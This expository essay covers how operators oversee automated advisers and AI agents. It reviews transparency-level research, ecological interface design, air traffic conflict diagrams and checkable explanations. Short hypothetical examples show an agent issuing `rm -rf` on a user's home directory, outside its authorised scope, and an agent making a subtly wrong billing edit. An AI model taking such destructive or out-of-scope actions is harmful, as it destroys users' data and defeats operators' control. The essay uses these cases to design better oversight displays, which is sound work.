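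In a 2014 report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen and colleagues proposed the model that most later experiments cite. They based it on situation awareness, the ability to perceive what is happening, understand it, and predict what will happen next. Alonso and de la Puente (2018), in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, list the model's three levels of transparency, one for each of these abilities. Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals, plans and progress. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind its behaviour and the limits it faces. Level 3 adds predictions, including the probability of success or failure. The levels match Wiener's three questions almost exactly.

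The two lists differ most on performance. Lee and See's includes how often the system has been right before, while Chen's includes what the system predicts this time. A past record is the same for every proposal, so it can't by itself help an operator pick out the bad ones.

### One air traffic proposal at each level

A made-up example from air traffic control shows what each level adds. Aircraft A is flying north and aircraft B is flying east, both at 35,000 feet and 480 knots. A is 80 nautical miles from the point where their paths cross, and B is 84. If nobody acts, they will pass about 2.8 nautical miles apart in a little over ten minutes. Controllers have to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so the system proposes that A descend to 33,000 feet.

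| Level | What the controller sees | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal and action | Keep A and B apart. Descend A to 33,000 feet now. | A goal the controller does not share, the wrong aircraft, an action the controller has ruled out |
| 2. Reasons | A and B will pass 2.8 nautical miles apart at the same height. No other aircraft affects the plan. | An aircraft left out, an outdated belief about what B will do |
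| 3. Expected result and uncertainty | A reaches 33,000 feet in two to four minutes, at least six minutes before the crossing, if its crew starts down at once. | A result the controller can't accept, an assumption that will not hold |

Suppose the controller wants to give A a smooth flight because a passenger is ill, and knows that the air is rough at 33,000 feet. The controller can see that problem from level 1 alone. If the controller has just told B to climb, there is no conflict left to solve, and the controller can see from level 2 that the system has not accounted for the instruction. Level 3 matters if A's crew has been slow to answer the radio all morning, because the forecast depends on a prompt descent.

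Suppose that a third aircraft, C, is flying at 33,000 feet across A's path, and the system has overlooked it. At level 1, the controller can catch the error by remembering C. Level 2 makes this much easier, since anybody looking at the radar can see that "no other aircraft" is false. Level 3 makes it harder if the controller reads only the forecast, because a system that has overlooked C will confidently predict a safe descent. Anything missing from the system's reasoning will also be missing from its forecast, so an operator needs to see what the forecast is based on as well as the predicted result.

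At every level, the controller catches an error by comparing the display with something they already know, such as their own goal, the traffic on the radar or the habits of a crew. If the radar shows the wrong height for B, the goal, the reasons and the forecast will be consistent with each other but useless. The display also does not protect the controller if the system's stated goals or reasons are untrue, and it does not by itself show which other actions are possible.

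### What seventeen studies found

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three research databases for experiments that compared more transparent with less transparent automation in safety-critical work. They started from 1,575 papers and kept 17. More than half concerned military tasks, mostly with drones and robots. Because participants' level of control varied widely, the reviewers sorted the studies by what participants had to do.

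| Participants' role | Studies | Pattern of results |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to proposals | 6 | Three studies found better acceptance of right proposals and better refusal of wrong ones, with no added workload |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Mostly faster responses and better detection of problems, with one clear exception |
| Monitor only | 6 | No consistent effect, and hardly any measurement of performance |

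The first row is the best evidence for this view, because participants refused more wrong proposals, which persuasion would not explain. In a typical task, a system suggested which unmanned vehicles should defend a base, and participants had to choose the best plan. Two of the studies found that participants answered faster with more transparency, one found that they answered more slowly, and one found no difference.

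However, participants in several of these experiments were told to check the proposals, sometimes against a list of criteria or constraints. Someone with that instruction, a list and no other work will use whatever information the display offers, but an office worker on the fiftieth approval of the day may not.

The exception in the second row involves the system that most resembles an AI agent. Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear control-room operators. In the first two, displays showed what the automation was doing next to each piece of equipment, and operators responded faster, noticed more deviations and reported less workload. In the third, an agent started up the whole plant by itself, and separate screens showed its current step, alerts, list of actions and history. These screens brought no benefit, and operators noticed fewer deviations in the plant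 and checked less of the system's information than without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not watch the plant and the agent at once, and that the extra screens drew their attention away from the plant.

That result is a problem for anyone who hopes to control a coding agent by reading its plan as it works. The operator has to follow the agent and the files it is changing, and reading the plan takes time away from the files. But the result comes from a single experiment, which can't separate the effect of a more independent agent from the effect of separate screens.

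There is too little evidence on monitoring to support a conclusion. Only one of the six studies measured performance as well as workload and situation awareness, and it found no differences. Participants in these studies could not intervene, so there was little performance to measure.

The studies have several weaknesses. Twelve of the 17 used people with no expertise in the task, often students, and the number of participants ranged from 10 to 176. Researchers also measured situation awareness in different ways. In one study, a test of participants' knowledge of the situation showed an improvement, but their ratings of their own awareness did not. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a promising trend, which is the most the studies justify.

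### Transparent advice from a system that is usually right

People tend to check a system less as it becomes more reliable, which leaves them worse prepared for its rare mistakes. Transparency should help by making those mistakes visible at a glance. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 193 people, mostly students, who chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 120 missions.

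The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. The weight of each factor varied by mission, and hazards on the map, such as thunderstorms, could alter the values. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle as Plan A and offered the other as Plan B. Participants had a minute to choose a plan and judge whether the adviser's information was accurate, and then learned whether they had been right.

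The adviser could err by leaving out a hazard or miscalculating its effect. It was reliable on 65% of missions for half the participants and on 90% for the other half. All participants saw how it compared the two vehicles and the final score it gave each one. In the high-transparency groups, the display also showed which hazards the adviser had counted and how much each had changed the score. If the adviser had overlooked a thunderstorm, the storm's symbol was missing from the chart, so a participant could catch the omission by comparing the chart with the map.

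| | Medium transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right Plan A and judged the information correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Error-catching rate with the 90% adviser | 67% | 65% |

Transparency made people faster and better at accepting good advice for the right reasons. With medium transparency, they were worse at this when the adviser was less reliable, but with high transparency, the adviser's reliability made little difference. So the extra information kept people from dismissing good advice just because the adviser had a poor record.

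But the extra information did not help people catch errors. With the 90% adviser, participants accepted about a third of the wrong recommendations in both versions. Within the high-transparency groups, the error-catching rate was 76% with the 65% adviser and only 65% with the 90% adviser. The more reliable the adviser was, the less its openness seemed to protect people from its mistakes. (This difference comes from a comparison that the researchers had planned in advance, and their overall test for such an interaction was not significant. The 90% adviser also gave inaccurate information on only 12 of the 120 missions, so each person's error-catching rate rests on a dozen trials at most.)

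Gegoff and colleagues suspect that participants stopped studying the chart once they learned that the adviser was nearly always right. Participants with both a transparent display and a reliable adviser made the quickest correct decisions, which fits this explanation. But the experiment did not track where participants looked, so they may equally have looked at the chart and misunderstood it.

With more transparency, operators worked faster and rejected good advice less often, while their protection against errors stayed about the same. This pattern differs from persuasion, because acceptance of wrong advice did not clearly rise, and neither did trust in the adviser or confidence in correct decisions. The gains are useful when mistakes do little harm, but they make the operator no safer when a command could delete a home directory.

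Transparency can also make people's decisions less accurate. Gegoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which this happened because transparency inclined people to agree with the automation. Reduced checking may be one reason. In a study reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, airline pilots had to check a planner's suggestions for diverting aircraft to other airports, and they did less checking when the planner was more transparent. The same may have happened in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where people agreed with more of the AI's wrong answers about beer reviews when they saw an explanation. Operators who are shown a system's reasons may check them, or may assume that somebody already has.

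### Whether anyone has tested the display of goals

Every study in van de Merwe and colleagues' review added transparency cumulatively. One group might see the system's proposed plan, the next the plan and its reasons, and the last the plan, the reasons and the forecast. Critics of this view can fairly object that this design doesn't show what stating a goal contributes by itself.

Three kinds of content can be combined in eight ways. A cumulative design covers at most four: nothing, level 1, levels 1 and 2, and all three levels. It can measure what reasons add to a stated goal and what a forecast adds to both, but not what a forecast adds without reasons. If every version includes the goal, the experiment can't measure the effect of stating it.

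The objection is weaker for reasons than for goals. In one of Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments, operators reported better situation awareness when a spoken message included the reason for an equipment failure than when it only named the equipment. Only the reason differed between the messages, so it probably caused the improvement, although the improvement was in operators' own ratings. Gegoff and colleagues likewise kept most of the display constant and added only the details of the calculation. Reasons can't always be completely separated from actions, because a reason makes little sense without the action it explains.

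Testing whether displayed goals help operators has a more basic problem than the order in which researchers add information. Gegoff and colleagues' adviser made mistakes about hazards, but it always shared the participants' goal of picking the best vehicle. The statement "Goal: choose the best vehicle" would have accompanied every recommendation, right or wrong, giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. Even a perfect comparison of all eight displays would therefore have found the statement useless in that task. To test whether displayed goals help, researchers would have to include proposals that competently pursue the wrong goal, such as a plan that saves fuel when the mission calls for speed.

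A small experiment from the review shows the same problem with forecasts. Participants supervised a robot that reported what it detected and how it responded, for example that it was turning left because of an obstacle on the right. Another version added that the turn was meant to avoid a collision. The addition made no difference to participants' situation awareness, which is unsurprising because people already know why a robot steers around obstacles.

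Earlier reviewers whom van de Merwe and colleagues discuss found that researchers disagreed about which information belonged to which level. Gegoff and colleagues put the list of hazards in level 3 because it shows projected effects, but one could just as well call it a reason and put it in level 2. A finding that "level 3 helps" therefore can't be carried over from one system to another. It is safer to name the information, such as a list of the hazards counted, and the errors it can expose.

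As a result, the case for displaying goals still rests mostly on incidents. Ten of the reports that Sarter and Woods collected came from pilots who had lost track of which target height or speed the computer was following. In some of those cases, the pilots had set one target on the control panel and another in the computer, and did not realise which one took priority. Stating the active target explicitly addresses that confusion. Language-model agents can also misread their instructions, so wrong goals are probably more common with them than with an adviser whose goal the experimenters fixed in advance. None of the 17 studies tested that situation.

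### Controllers judge two air traffic agents

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked air traffic controllers what they could learn from a system's reasons and plans. The controllers watched two agents manage simulated traffic and commented aloud. The work is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. The project aims to develop agents that propose clearances, which are instructions for an aircraft to change height or direction.

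Hawk follows rules and does not plan beyond its next clearance. Falcon looks for the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the area. It then identifies the aircraft in the way and any others that affect those, and optimises the plans for the whole group together. For both agents, the display marked the aircraft that the agent treated as relevant to a decision and listed the agent's recent clearances. It also drew Falcon's planned paths. The researchers chose this content after talking to controllers, who also think in terms of relevant aircraft and plans.

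Controllers used the marked aircraft to diagnose a mistake. Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because a faster one was behind it, but the controllers pointed out that the second was only 12 knots faster. At that rate it gains one nautical mile every five minutes, so they did not consider it relevant. The clearance alone might have shown them that Hawk was being cautious, but not why. They found the error, which is the kind level 2 should expose, by comparing Hawk's reason with their own reading of the traffic.

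Controllers' reactions to the plans were more mixed. They saw the benefit of complete plans for every aircraft, but one said of Falcon's display that "it is a lot to interpret". Hawk was generally easier to follow, even though it had no plan to show. But the controllers could not understand why Hawk kept steering one aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation. Hawk's display showed the clearances and the relevant aircraft, which did not explain the decision.

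These are preliminary findings from a small, exploratory study. Procter and colleagues do not give the number of controllers, and they did not plant errors or measure how often the controllers caught errors. The controllers watched the agents instead of accepting or refusing clearances, so the study belongs with the monitoring experiments, where the evidence for transparency is weakest. The two agents made decisions differently and displayed different information, so the comparison can't show whether Falcon's plans helped or hindered.

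Controllers became more negative about an agent when it repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. They also withheld trust when an agent's behaviour was safe and easy to understand but fell short of what they considered good controlling. In both cases, the display was useful to them because they had a professional standard to judge the agent against. A student volunteer shown the same marked aircraft could not have known that 12 knots was too little to matter.

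## The view that operators need to see the limits and options of the task

The controllers who watched Hawk had to judge its reasons by their own standard. Some designers would display more of that standard by showing which actions are possible and which would cause harm. This kind of display describes the task, unlike a transparency display, which describes the system.

An operator who can see which actions are safe can judge a proposal in the same way whether it comes from an AI system, a colleague or their own intuition. They don't need the system's reasons, so it matters less if those reasons are false or merely persuasive. Right proposals almost never fall in the unsafe area, so a proposal that does has a likelihood ratio close to zero, and the operator has good grounds to refuse it. A display of the safe actions also shows the operator the alternatives, whereas an operator who has seen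 only the system's plan has to work out an alternative after refusing it. If the system breaks down, the operator can still use the display to take over.

### Faults that no designer foresaw

Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, set out the theory behind such displays. "Ecology" here means the operator's working environment, which the display is supposed to make visible. The idea came from Risø, a Danish research laboratory whose staff had reviewed 29 serious cases in the nuclear industry and 100 accidents in air transport. The errors behind these accidents arose when operators met situations that the designers had not anticipated. Designers usually listed possible faults and displayed the information needed to diagnose each one, so the displays were not designed to help with faults missing from the list.

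Vicente and Rasmussen start instead from the relationships that hold whenever the process works properly, which they call constraints. A water tank, for example, obeys

change in volume = inflow − outflow.

If 10 litres a minute flow into a tank and 6 flow out, the tank should gain 4 litres a minute. If it gains only 1, the operator can see that something is wrong, even if nobody predicted the problem and they don't know whether the tank leaks or a gauge is faulty. They need all three numbers for this, because a gain of 1 litre a minute looks normal without the outflow reading. Since nobody can know in advance which constraint a fault will break, Vicente and Rasmussen conclude that the display should cover every constraint that matters to the operator's goals.

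The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows what can happen when a display leaves out a limit of the task. Operators judged the amount of cooling water in the reactor system from the level in one vessel, the pressurizer. This worked as long as the water stayed liquid. During the accident some of it boiled, and the operators inferred that the pressurizer held a great deal of water when it was mostly full of steam. They needed a display that showed when the water had reached boiling conditions, because their usual method stopped working at that point.

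Vicente and Rasmussen also report an early test with a simulated system of two heated reservoirs. One display showed only component settings and the variables that operators had to keep on target. The other added quantities such as mass and energy flow. Participants watched each event for 25 to 30 seconds and then diagnosed it, without training on faults or feedback on their answers. The fuller display led to better diagnoses, mainly among participants with theoretical expertise in such systems. Participants did not run the process, so the test concerns Leveson's third condition for control, a correct model, and not the ability to act.

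### Five levels, read upwards and downwards

Vicente and Rasmussen organise the constraints into levels, because a screen that listed every constraint would be unreadable. They found five levels useful for industrial processes. Berning's (2021) Delft University of Technology thesis, *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, applies these levels to rerouting aircraft.

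| Level | What it describes | In air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the whole system is for | Safe and efficient travel through the airspace |
| Abstract function | The principles that serve the purpose | Movement, separation, economy |
| Generalised function | The processes that put the principles into practice | Routing, obstruction, aircraft performance |
| Physical function | The components | Aircraft, restricted airspace, waypoints |
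| Physical form | Their state and location | Positions, speeds, headings, shapes |

Means-ends relations connect the levels. Moving up from an item answers why it matters, and moving down answers how somebody achieves it.

Suppose a system proposes sending aircraft A through a waypoint, a fixed point on the map, slightly east of its route. The waypoint's coordinates belong to the lowest level. At successively higher levels, the coordinates define the waypoint, the waypoint changes A's route, the new route keeps A at least 5 nautical miles from aircraft B, and that separation keeps both aircraft safe. A controller who can't connect each level to the next has reason to question the proposal. For example, if B has already turned away, the new route no longer contributes to separation.

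Going down the hierarchy, the controller starts from safety and asks how to achieve it. One answer is to keep the aircraft apart, which the controller could do by sending A along any of the possible routes or by moving B instead. The controller can find an alternative to a proposal by going up to its purpose and then down another branch. The hierarchy therefore helps the controller form alternatives as well as judge what the system suggests.

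A hierarchy organised by function also saves effort. Vicente and Rasmussen give the example of a technician repairing a television, who first identifies the faulty function, such as the power supply, and then examines only the parts connected to it. A hierarchy that listed the parts by their position in the cabinet would not narrow the search, because neighbouring parts can serve unrelated purposes.

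### Drawing the speeds and headings that lead to conflict

Air traffic control has a well-developed display of this kind, the solution space diagram. It shows every combination of speed and heading that an aircraft could fly and marks the ones that would bring it too close to another. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) describes how to construct the diagram for two aircraft, A and B.

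1. Subtract B's velocity from A's. The result is A's velocity relative to B, or how A appears to move for somebody aboard B.
2. Draw a circle with a radius of 5 nautical miles around B, and two lines from A that just touch its sides. If A's relative velocity points between these lines, A will enter the circle unless somebody changes course or speed.
3. Shift this wedge by B's velocity. Controllers give instructions in actual headings and speeds, and after the shift they can compare A's actual velocity with the wedge directly.
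4. Keep only the ring between A's minimum and maximum speed, since A can't fly any other.
5. Add a wedge for each of the other aircraft nearby. Any part of the ring that stays clear is a safe choice.

The width of the wedge depends on the distance *d* between the aircraft. The line from A to B, the radius of the circle and the line that touches it form a right-angled triangle, so

half-angle of the conflict zone = arcsin(5/*d*).

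At 20 nautical miles this is about 14.5 degrees, and at 40 it is about 7.2. A nearby aircraft therefore rules out many more headings than a distant one.

In the previous section's example, A flies north and B flies east at 480 knots. They are 116 nautical miles apart, so the wedge's half-angle is about 2.5 degrees. A's relative velocity points 1.4 degrees away from B, which is inside the wedge. The table shows the smallest turns by A that would move its relative velocity outside the wedge.

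| When A turns | Distance between A and B | Half-angle | Smallest safe right turn | Smallest safe left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 116 nautical miles | 2.5° | 2.1° | 7.7° |
| In 5 minutes | 59 nautical miles | 4.8° | 4.2° | 15.1° |
| In 8 minutes | 26 nautical miles | 11.3° | 9.8° | 35.2° |

A controller with this diagram would see at once that turning A left by 5 degrees is unsafe and that turning it right by 5 degrees now is safe. They would also see whether changing speed could work. A would have to fly faster than 498 knots or slower than 419. If its limits at this height are 440 and 490 knots, it has to turn or change height.

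Van Paassen and colleagues contrast this with the more common approach, in which an algorithm predicts how close the aircraft will come and works out a solution, and the pilot sees only the result. Naval officers have used the same geometry since 1892 with the Battenberg course indicator, a mechanical calculator based on relative motion.

The diagram has limitations too. Its calculation assumes that aircraft turn instantly. Early versions of a similar display for pilots assumed the same, so an aircraft that aimed just outside the wedge could still be in conflict once it had finished turning. Later versions allow for the turn, but only if the pilot flies it in the usual way. The diagram also doesn't show height, so the previous section's proposal, a descent to 33,000 feet, would not appear on it even though it would solve the conflict.

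Each additional choice adds a dimension, and van Paassen and colleagues say that designers then need to provide several views or let operators try out an action and see its effect. NASA (2010) describes one solution that uses separate scales for direction, speed and rate of climb, each marked with its safe and unsafe ranges. Such a scale usually shows the effect of changing one quantity while the others stay fixed, so it can miss a safe combination of a small turn and a small change of speed.

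### An experiment with faulty positions

A display of limits is only as accurate as its data. Clark Borst and colleagues (2017) at Delft tested whether people who use a solution space diagram to judge automated advice notice when the diagram's data are wrong. Their simulated radar screen showed the true positions of aircraft, but the diagrams used the positions the aircraft broadcast, which field studies had found to be off by as much as 7.5 nautical miles.

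An error of this size can make dangerous headings look safe. Suppose B is 40 nautical miles away and flying across A's line of sight, and its broadcast position lags 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one. The wedge on the diagram then points almost 11 degrees off to one side. The wedge is only about 14 degrees wide, so roughly three-quarters of the headings that lead towards B look safe.

The 16 participants were students and staff of an aerospace department who already knew the diagram, but none was a professional controller. All could open the diagram for any aircraft and compare it with the radar. Half had to work out which wedge belonged to which aircraft from the wedge's shape and direction. The other half had explicit means-ends links, which let them click on a wedge to highlight its aircraft on the radar, or point at an aircraft to highlight its wedge.

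Each participant completed four measured runs, two in orderly traffic and two in complex traffic, with about 11 aircraft on the screen. During each run the system issued four advisories, each proposing how to avoid a conflict or send an aircraft towards its exit. The participant had 30 seconds to accept or reject each advisory, which took effect if they did nothing. In one orderly run and one complex run, the broadcast position of one aircraft lagged by 7.5 nautical miles, which made three of the four advisories wrong. Participants knew that such errors could occur, but not how often or in which aircraft. Three further runs without advisories made faults seem rarer.

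| Measure | Effect of the explicit links |
|---|---|
| Finding the faulty aircraft and explaining the error | Better in complex traffic |
| Accepting right advisories | No significant difference |
| Rejecting wrong advisories | More rejections, but no significant difference |
| Response time and number of diagrams opened | Slower and more in orderly traffic with a fault, otherwise no significant difference |
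| Workload | No significant difference |

The improvement in diagnosis is the main evidence for the links, and it isn't strong. It comes from two groups of eight people, it is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and Borst and colleagues compared the groups on many measures. However, they also cite supporting evidence from an experiment by Burns on displays that placed related information at different distances. People diagnosed faults fastest and most accurately with the most integrated display, although they first noticed a fault sooner with a less integrated one.

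Better diagnosis did not lead to clearly better decisions. Six of each participant's 16 advisories were wrong. Participants often accepted these, and only three rejected nearly all of them. Two of those three had the links and usually started by clicking on the wedge to find the aircraft responsible. That was the quickest way to trace a problem, but only three of the eight participants with the links discovered it.

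Part of the gap may come from timing, since a participant who found the fault during the last advisory got full credit for the diagnosis despite having already answered the other advisories. Some people also misread the fault, thinking the aircraft was slightly to the side of its reported track, so they took the advice to be inefficient when it was unsafe.

### Accepting advice in order to override it

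Borst and colleagues expected participants to inspect an advisory, decide whether it was valid and then accept or reject it. Only six did so. The other ten, including most of the people with the links, tried to take manual control of as many aircraft as possible. The simulator let them steer an aircraft only after they had answered an advisory for it, and either answer unlocked it, so they used the buttons to unlock aircraft and then flew them as they wanted.

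The simulator also made accepting easier. Participants who rejected a conflict advisory had to give at least two commands, one to solve the conflict and one to send the aircraft back on course, while those who accepted it only had to give the second. For an exit advisory, they had to give one command if they rejected it and none if they accepted it. The accept button was also more conveniently placed, above the reject button. Accepting first was a sensible choice for a participant who planned to steer the aircraft anyway.

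A participant may accept a wrong advisory because they believe it, or to take control of the aircraft and correct its course a moment later. The simulator recorded both as failures to reject wrong advice. But the error-catching rate includes wrong proposals that the operator corrects, so the second case counts as catching the error. The rejection counts can therefore understate how well people controlled the traffic. To measure control, researchers would have to check what happened to each aircraft after the participant responded, especially whether it came too close to another.

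The same problem affects coding agents. A developer who approves an edit and immediately rewrites half of it is still counted as satisfied in the approval rate. When an action can't be undone, such as a deletion, the developer can't accept it first and correct it later.

Borst and colleagues suggest that the diagram encouraged people to take over because it showed them many solutions besides the one proposed. Some participants with the links became frustrated when they saw that moving a different aircraft would be better but the simulator would not let them. The researchers describe a dilemma between giving people insight and getting them to comply with a single piece of advice. This is a dilemma only if the goal is compliance, because an operator who sees a better option and takes it has more control. A drawback is that a few participants gave almost twice as many commands as they needed.

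Professional controllers have also used the triangle display. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* followed up the finding that controllers sometimes rejected their own earlier solutions when they believed a machine had produced them. In simulations with 14 controllers, the type of display made little difference. But in questionnaires, the controllers said the triangles made it easier to understand why the automation had suggested a solution. Bansal and colleagues had found a similar gap between people's opinions of highlighted reviews and the effect of the highlighting.

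### Showing the limits together with the system's reasoning

An operator can also have both kinds of display. Berning calls information about the task's limits "domain transparency" and information about the system's reasoning "agent transparency", and argues that agent transparency should build on domain transparency. A map of the task shows what is possible, and layers added to it show how the system has interpreted the task.

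He tested this with a map that marks where an aircraft could detour without coming too close to others or arriving too late. An algorithm proposed the detour by dividing the airspace into square cells and time into steps, discarding routes that broke the rules, and choosing the shortest route or the one that left the most room. Additional layers of the display showed the cells, time steps, required separation and method of choosing.

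With both displays, a controller can see when the algorithm's route avoids a large safe area on the map, and can then check whether the cells were too coarse or the algorithm's safety margin too wide. Without the map, the controller would see consistent reasons for the algorithm's choice and have no sign that a better route existed.

Ten people answered questions about the algorithm's behaviour. Berning reports that more layers improved both their understanding of its decisions and how well they felt they understood them. Starting from the goal and adding detail worked better for questions about the algorithm's strategy, but starting from the technical details worked better for predictions. The traffic in the test did not move, and the questions measured understanding, so the results don't show whether controllers would catch errors in time.

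A designer can also build the planner on the map. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) presents an algorithm that searches for routes in the same space of safe and unsafe actions that the diagram displays. In a Dutch sector, the fastest version took 3.2 milliseconds per route on average. A controller could therefore propose a change and see the consequences immediately, which would help with choices that do not fit on a flat diagram. But any error in the map would affect both the planner and the display. In Borst and colleagues' experiment, the radar exposed the fault because it did not depend on the broadcast positions.

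### Whether open-ended work has limits to show

Air traffic control suits this approach unusually well. A few laws of motion and one rule about distance determine which headings are safe, and a computer can check them all. There is no comparable diagram for an AI agent that writes software or conducts research. Nobody can draw the set of all possible programs and shade the bad ones, and in research, people often learn what is possible only by trying it. Vicente and Rasmussen concede that designers can't display constraints they don't know.

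The objection rules out a complete map but not a partial one. Vicente and Rasmussen themselves suggest adding other kinds of limits to the display, including the boundaries of safe operation and the rules that an organisation has to follow. For an AI agent, such limits include:

- the authorised scope, or what the operator has allowed the agent to do for this task;
- its permissions, or what the computer will let it do;
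- reversibility, or which effects somebody could undo.

Applied to the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, with some invented details, a display of these limits might look like this.

| Item to delete | Within the authorised scope | Permitted by the computer | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tests/` | Yes | Yes | Yes, the project's history has a copy |
| `patches/` | Yes | Yes | Yes, the project's history has a copy |
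| `plan/` | Yes | Yes | No, nobody has saved a copy |
| `~/` | No | Yes | No, there is no backup |

An operator could read this table without knowing what `~/` stands for. The last row gives a reason to remove an item from the command, and the third gives a reason to save a copy first. Scope and permissions need separate columns because agents often run with all the rights of the person who started them. Like the solution space diagram, the table applies equally to a command that a colleague typed.

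However, an action can stay within all three limits and still be wrong. An agent might rewrite a billing program so that it skips customers who joined on 29 February. The edit is within scope, the computer permits it, and the operator can reverse it once somebody notices. The limits are like the boundary of an air traffic sector, which keeps an aircraft out of places where it should never go but doesn't show the other aircraft inside. Similarly, a research agent's spending limit doesn't show whether its hypothesis is worth testing.

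An incomplete diagram can even do harm. Vicente and Rasmussen describe experiments by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein in which people estimated the causes of failures from a diagram with some branches missing. They tended to ignore whatever the diagram left out, technical experts as much as novices. Telling people to consider missing causes reduced the effect but did not remove it. In Smith's similar study of management decisions, people given a deliberately incomplete diagram did worse than people given none.

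This mistake is easy to make with permissions. A display might list a file as off limits because the agent's file-reading tool can't open it, even though a shell command still can. An operator who relied on the display would be less careful than one without it. A designer should therefore show "not checked" and "not possible" as separate values.

Recent projects have begun to apply parts of this to generative AI. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026) presents a system that writes medication instructions for patients after a consultation, adapted to needs such as low vision or a cognitive disability. The system combines fixed rules, text from a language model, automated quality measures and human feedback, and is meant to show reviewers the risks and the ways to intervene. The design helps answer the objection because an open-ended task can contain parts with exact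 limits. There are many good ways to explain a prescription, but the dose in the text has to match the doctor's order. The project includes no user study, so it is unknown whether reviewers catch more errors with the system.

*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) describes a portal where an authorised person can review what agents are doing, ask a language model about their progress, add information and step in. This makes the work easier to follow and correct, but a record of what an agent did doesn't show the operator what else it could have done or where it should have stopped.

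Designers of such displays also have to find out what the limits are. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which experts were asked what they would need from a display to oversee an AI system doing work they had previously done themselves. People with that experience know many limits that aren't in any manual, such as the shift preferences that the German nurses' scheduling program ignored. Ecological interface design instead starts from an analysis of the work itself, because people's current habits may reflect the tools they happen to have. Open-ended work probably needs both methods, because an analysis can identify which files and accounts an agent could affect, but only the people who use them can say which losses would matter.

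## The view that operators need the means to check a proposal

The edit that skips customers who joined on 29 February stays within every limit a display could show. An operator could still catch it by running the new billing program on one customer with that joining date and seeing that it produces no invoice. The test takes a few minutes, whereas rewriting the program would take days, and the operator doesn't need to know how the agent arrived at the edit. Some researchers conclude that operators mainly need an easy way to check proposals. In their view, an explanation helps if it makes checking less work than redoing the task, and an account of the system's reasoning often doesn't do that.

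### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates the argument with a maze. If a system reports only that the maze has a way out, the operator has to believe it or solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the operator can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where every known method of finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking a solution is quick.

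The same kind of explanation can let an operator check one answer but not another. Suppose a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted reference work that states this. The operator can check the answer by reading that sentence. Another system classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighting may accurately show which words influenced the classification, but the operator can only check the answer by reading the whole review, which was the original task.

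Fok and Weld therefore consider an explanation's faithfulness, meaning whether it describes what actually led the system to its output, secondary for a single decision. A system could find the way out of a maze by one method and draw the path by another, and the drawing would be just as easy to check. The full list of a large model's numerical weights would be faithful but useless for checking a decision.

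Even a checkable explanation may be able to prove only one answer to a question, and not the opposite answer. If a proposed path through a maze crosses a wall, that path fails, but the maze may have another way out. Other questions need more than one path. If the system recommends the nearest of three exits, a path to that exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would help, although the operator would still have to trust that each path is the shortest.

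To support the argument, they sorted 29 pairings of a task with a type of explanation from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five pairings where they judged that it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well with only the AI's answer and confidence score.

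However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable after the studies had reported their results. One of the five successes may also have another explanation. In that experiment, by Bowman and colleagues, people questioned a chatbot before answering. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data on its factual questions and found that people were less likely to be right when the conversation went beyond one exchange. They suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest, which would explain part of the gain without any checking.

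### When a check is worth its cost

Even a cheap check costs something. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is wrong, *q* the chance that checking reveals the error, and *L* the loss that the operator then avoids. Checking pays when

*p* × *q* × *L* > cost of checking.

With *p* = 0.05, *q* = 0.8 and *L* = 200, a check is worth up to 8. If the system improves until *p* = 0.01, the same check is worth only 1.6. An operator who spends 5 on each check should therefore stop checking once the error rate falls below 5 ÷ (0.8 × 200), or about 3.1%.

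| Share of proposals that are wrong | Value of a check | Does a check costing 5 pay? | Errors that get through, per 100 proposals | Total cost per 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | Yes | 1 | 700 |
| 3% | 4.8 | No | 3 | 600 |
| 1% | 1.6 | No | 1 | 200 |

The operator makes the cheapest choice in every row, yet three times as many errors get through at a 3% error rate as at 5%. The same number get through at 1% as at 5%, so reducing the error rate from 5% to 1% saves the operator work but prevents no additional losses. With the 99.999% accurate adviser that Fok and Weld imagine, a check costing 5 is worthwhile only if the error would cost more than 625,000.

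A designer can counteract this by making checks easier. If a better display cut the effort of a check from 5 to 1.5, checking would be worthwhile again at an error rate of 1%, and only one error in 500 proposals would get through. An explanation can also raise *q* by showing the operator where to look. An explanation that only persuades the operator makes *p* seem smaller without changing *q* or the effort of checking.

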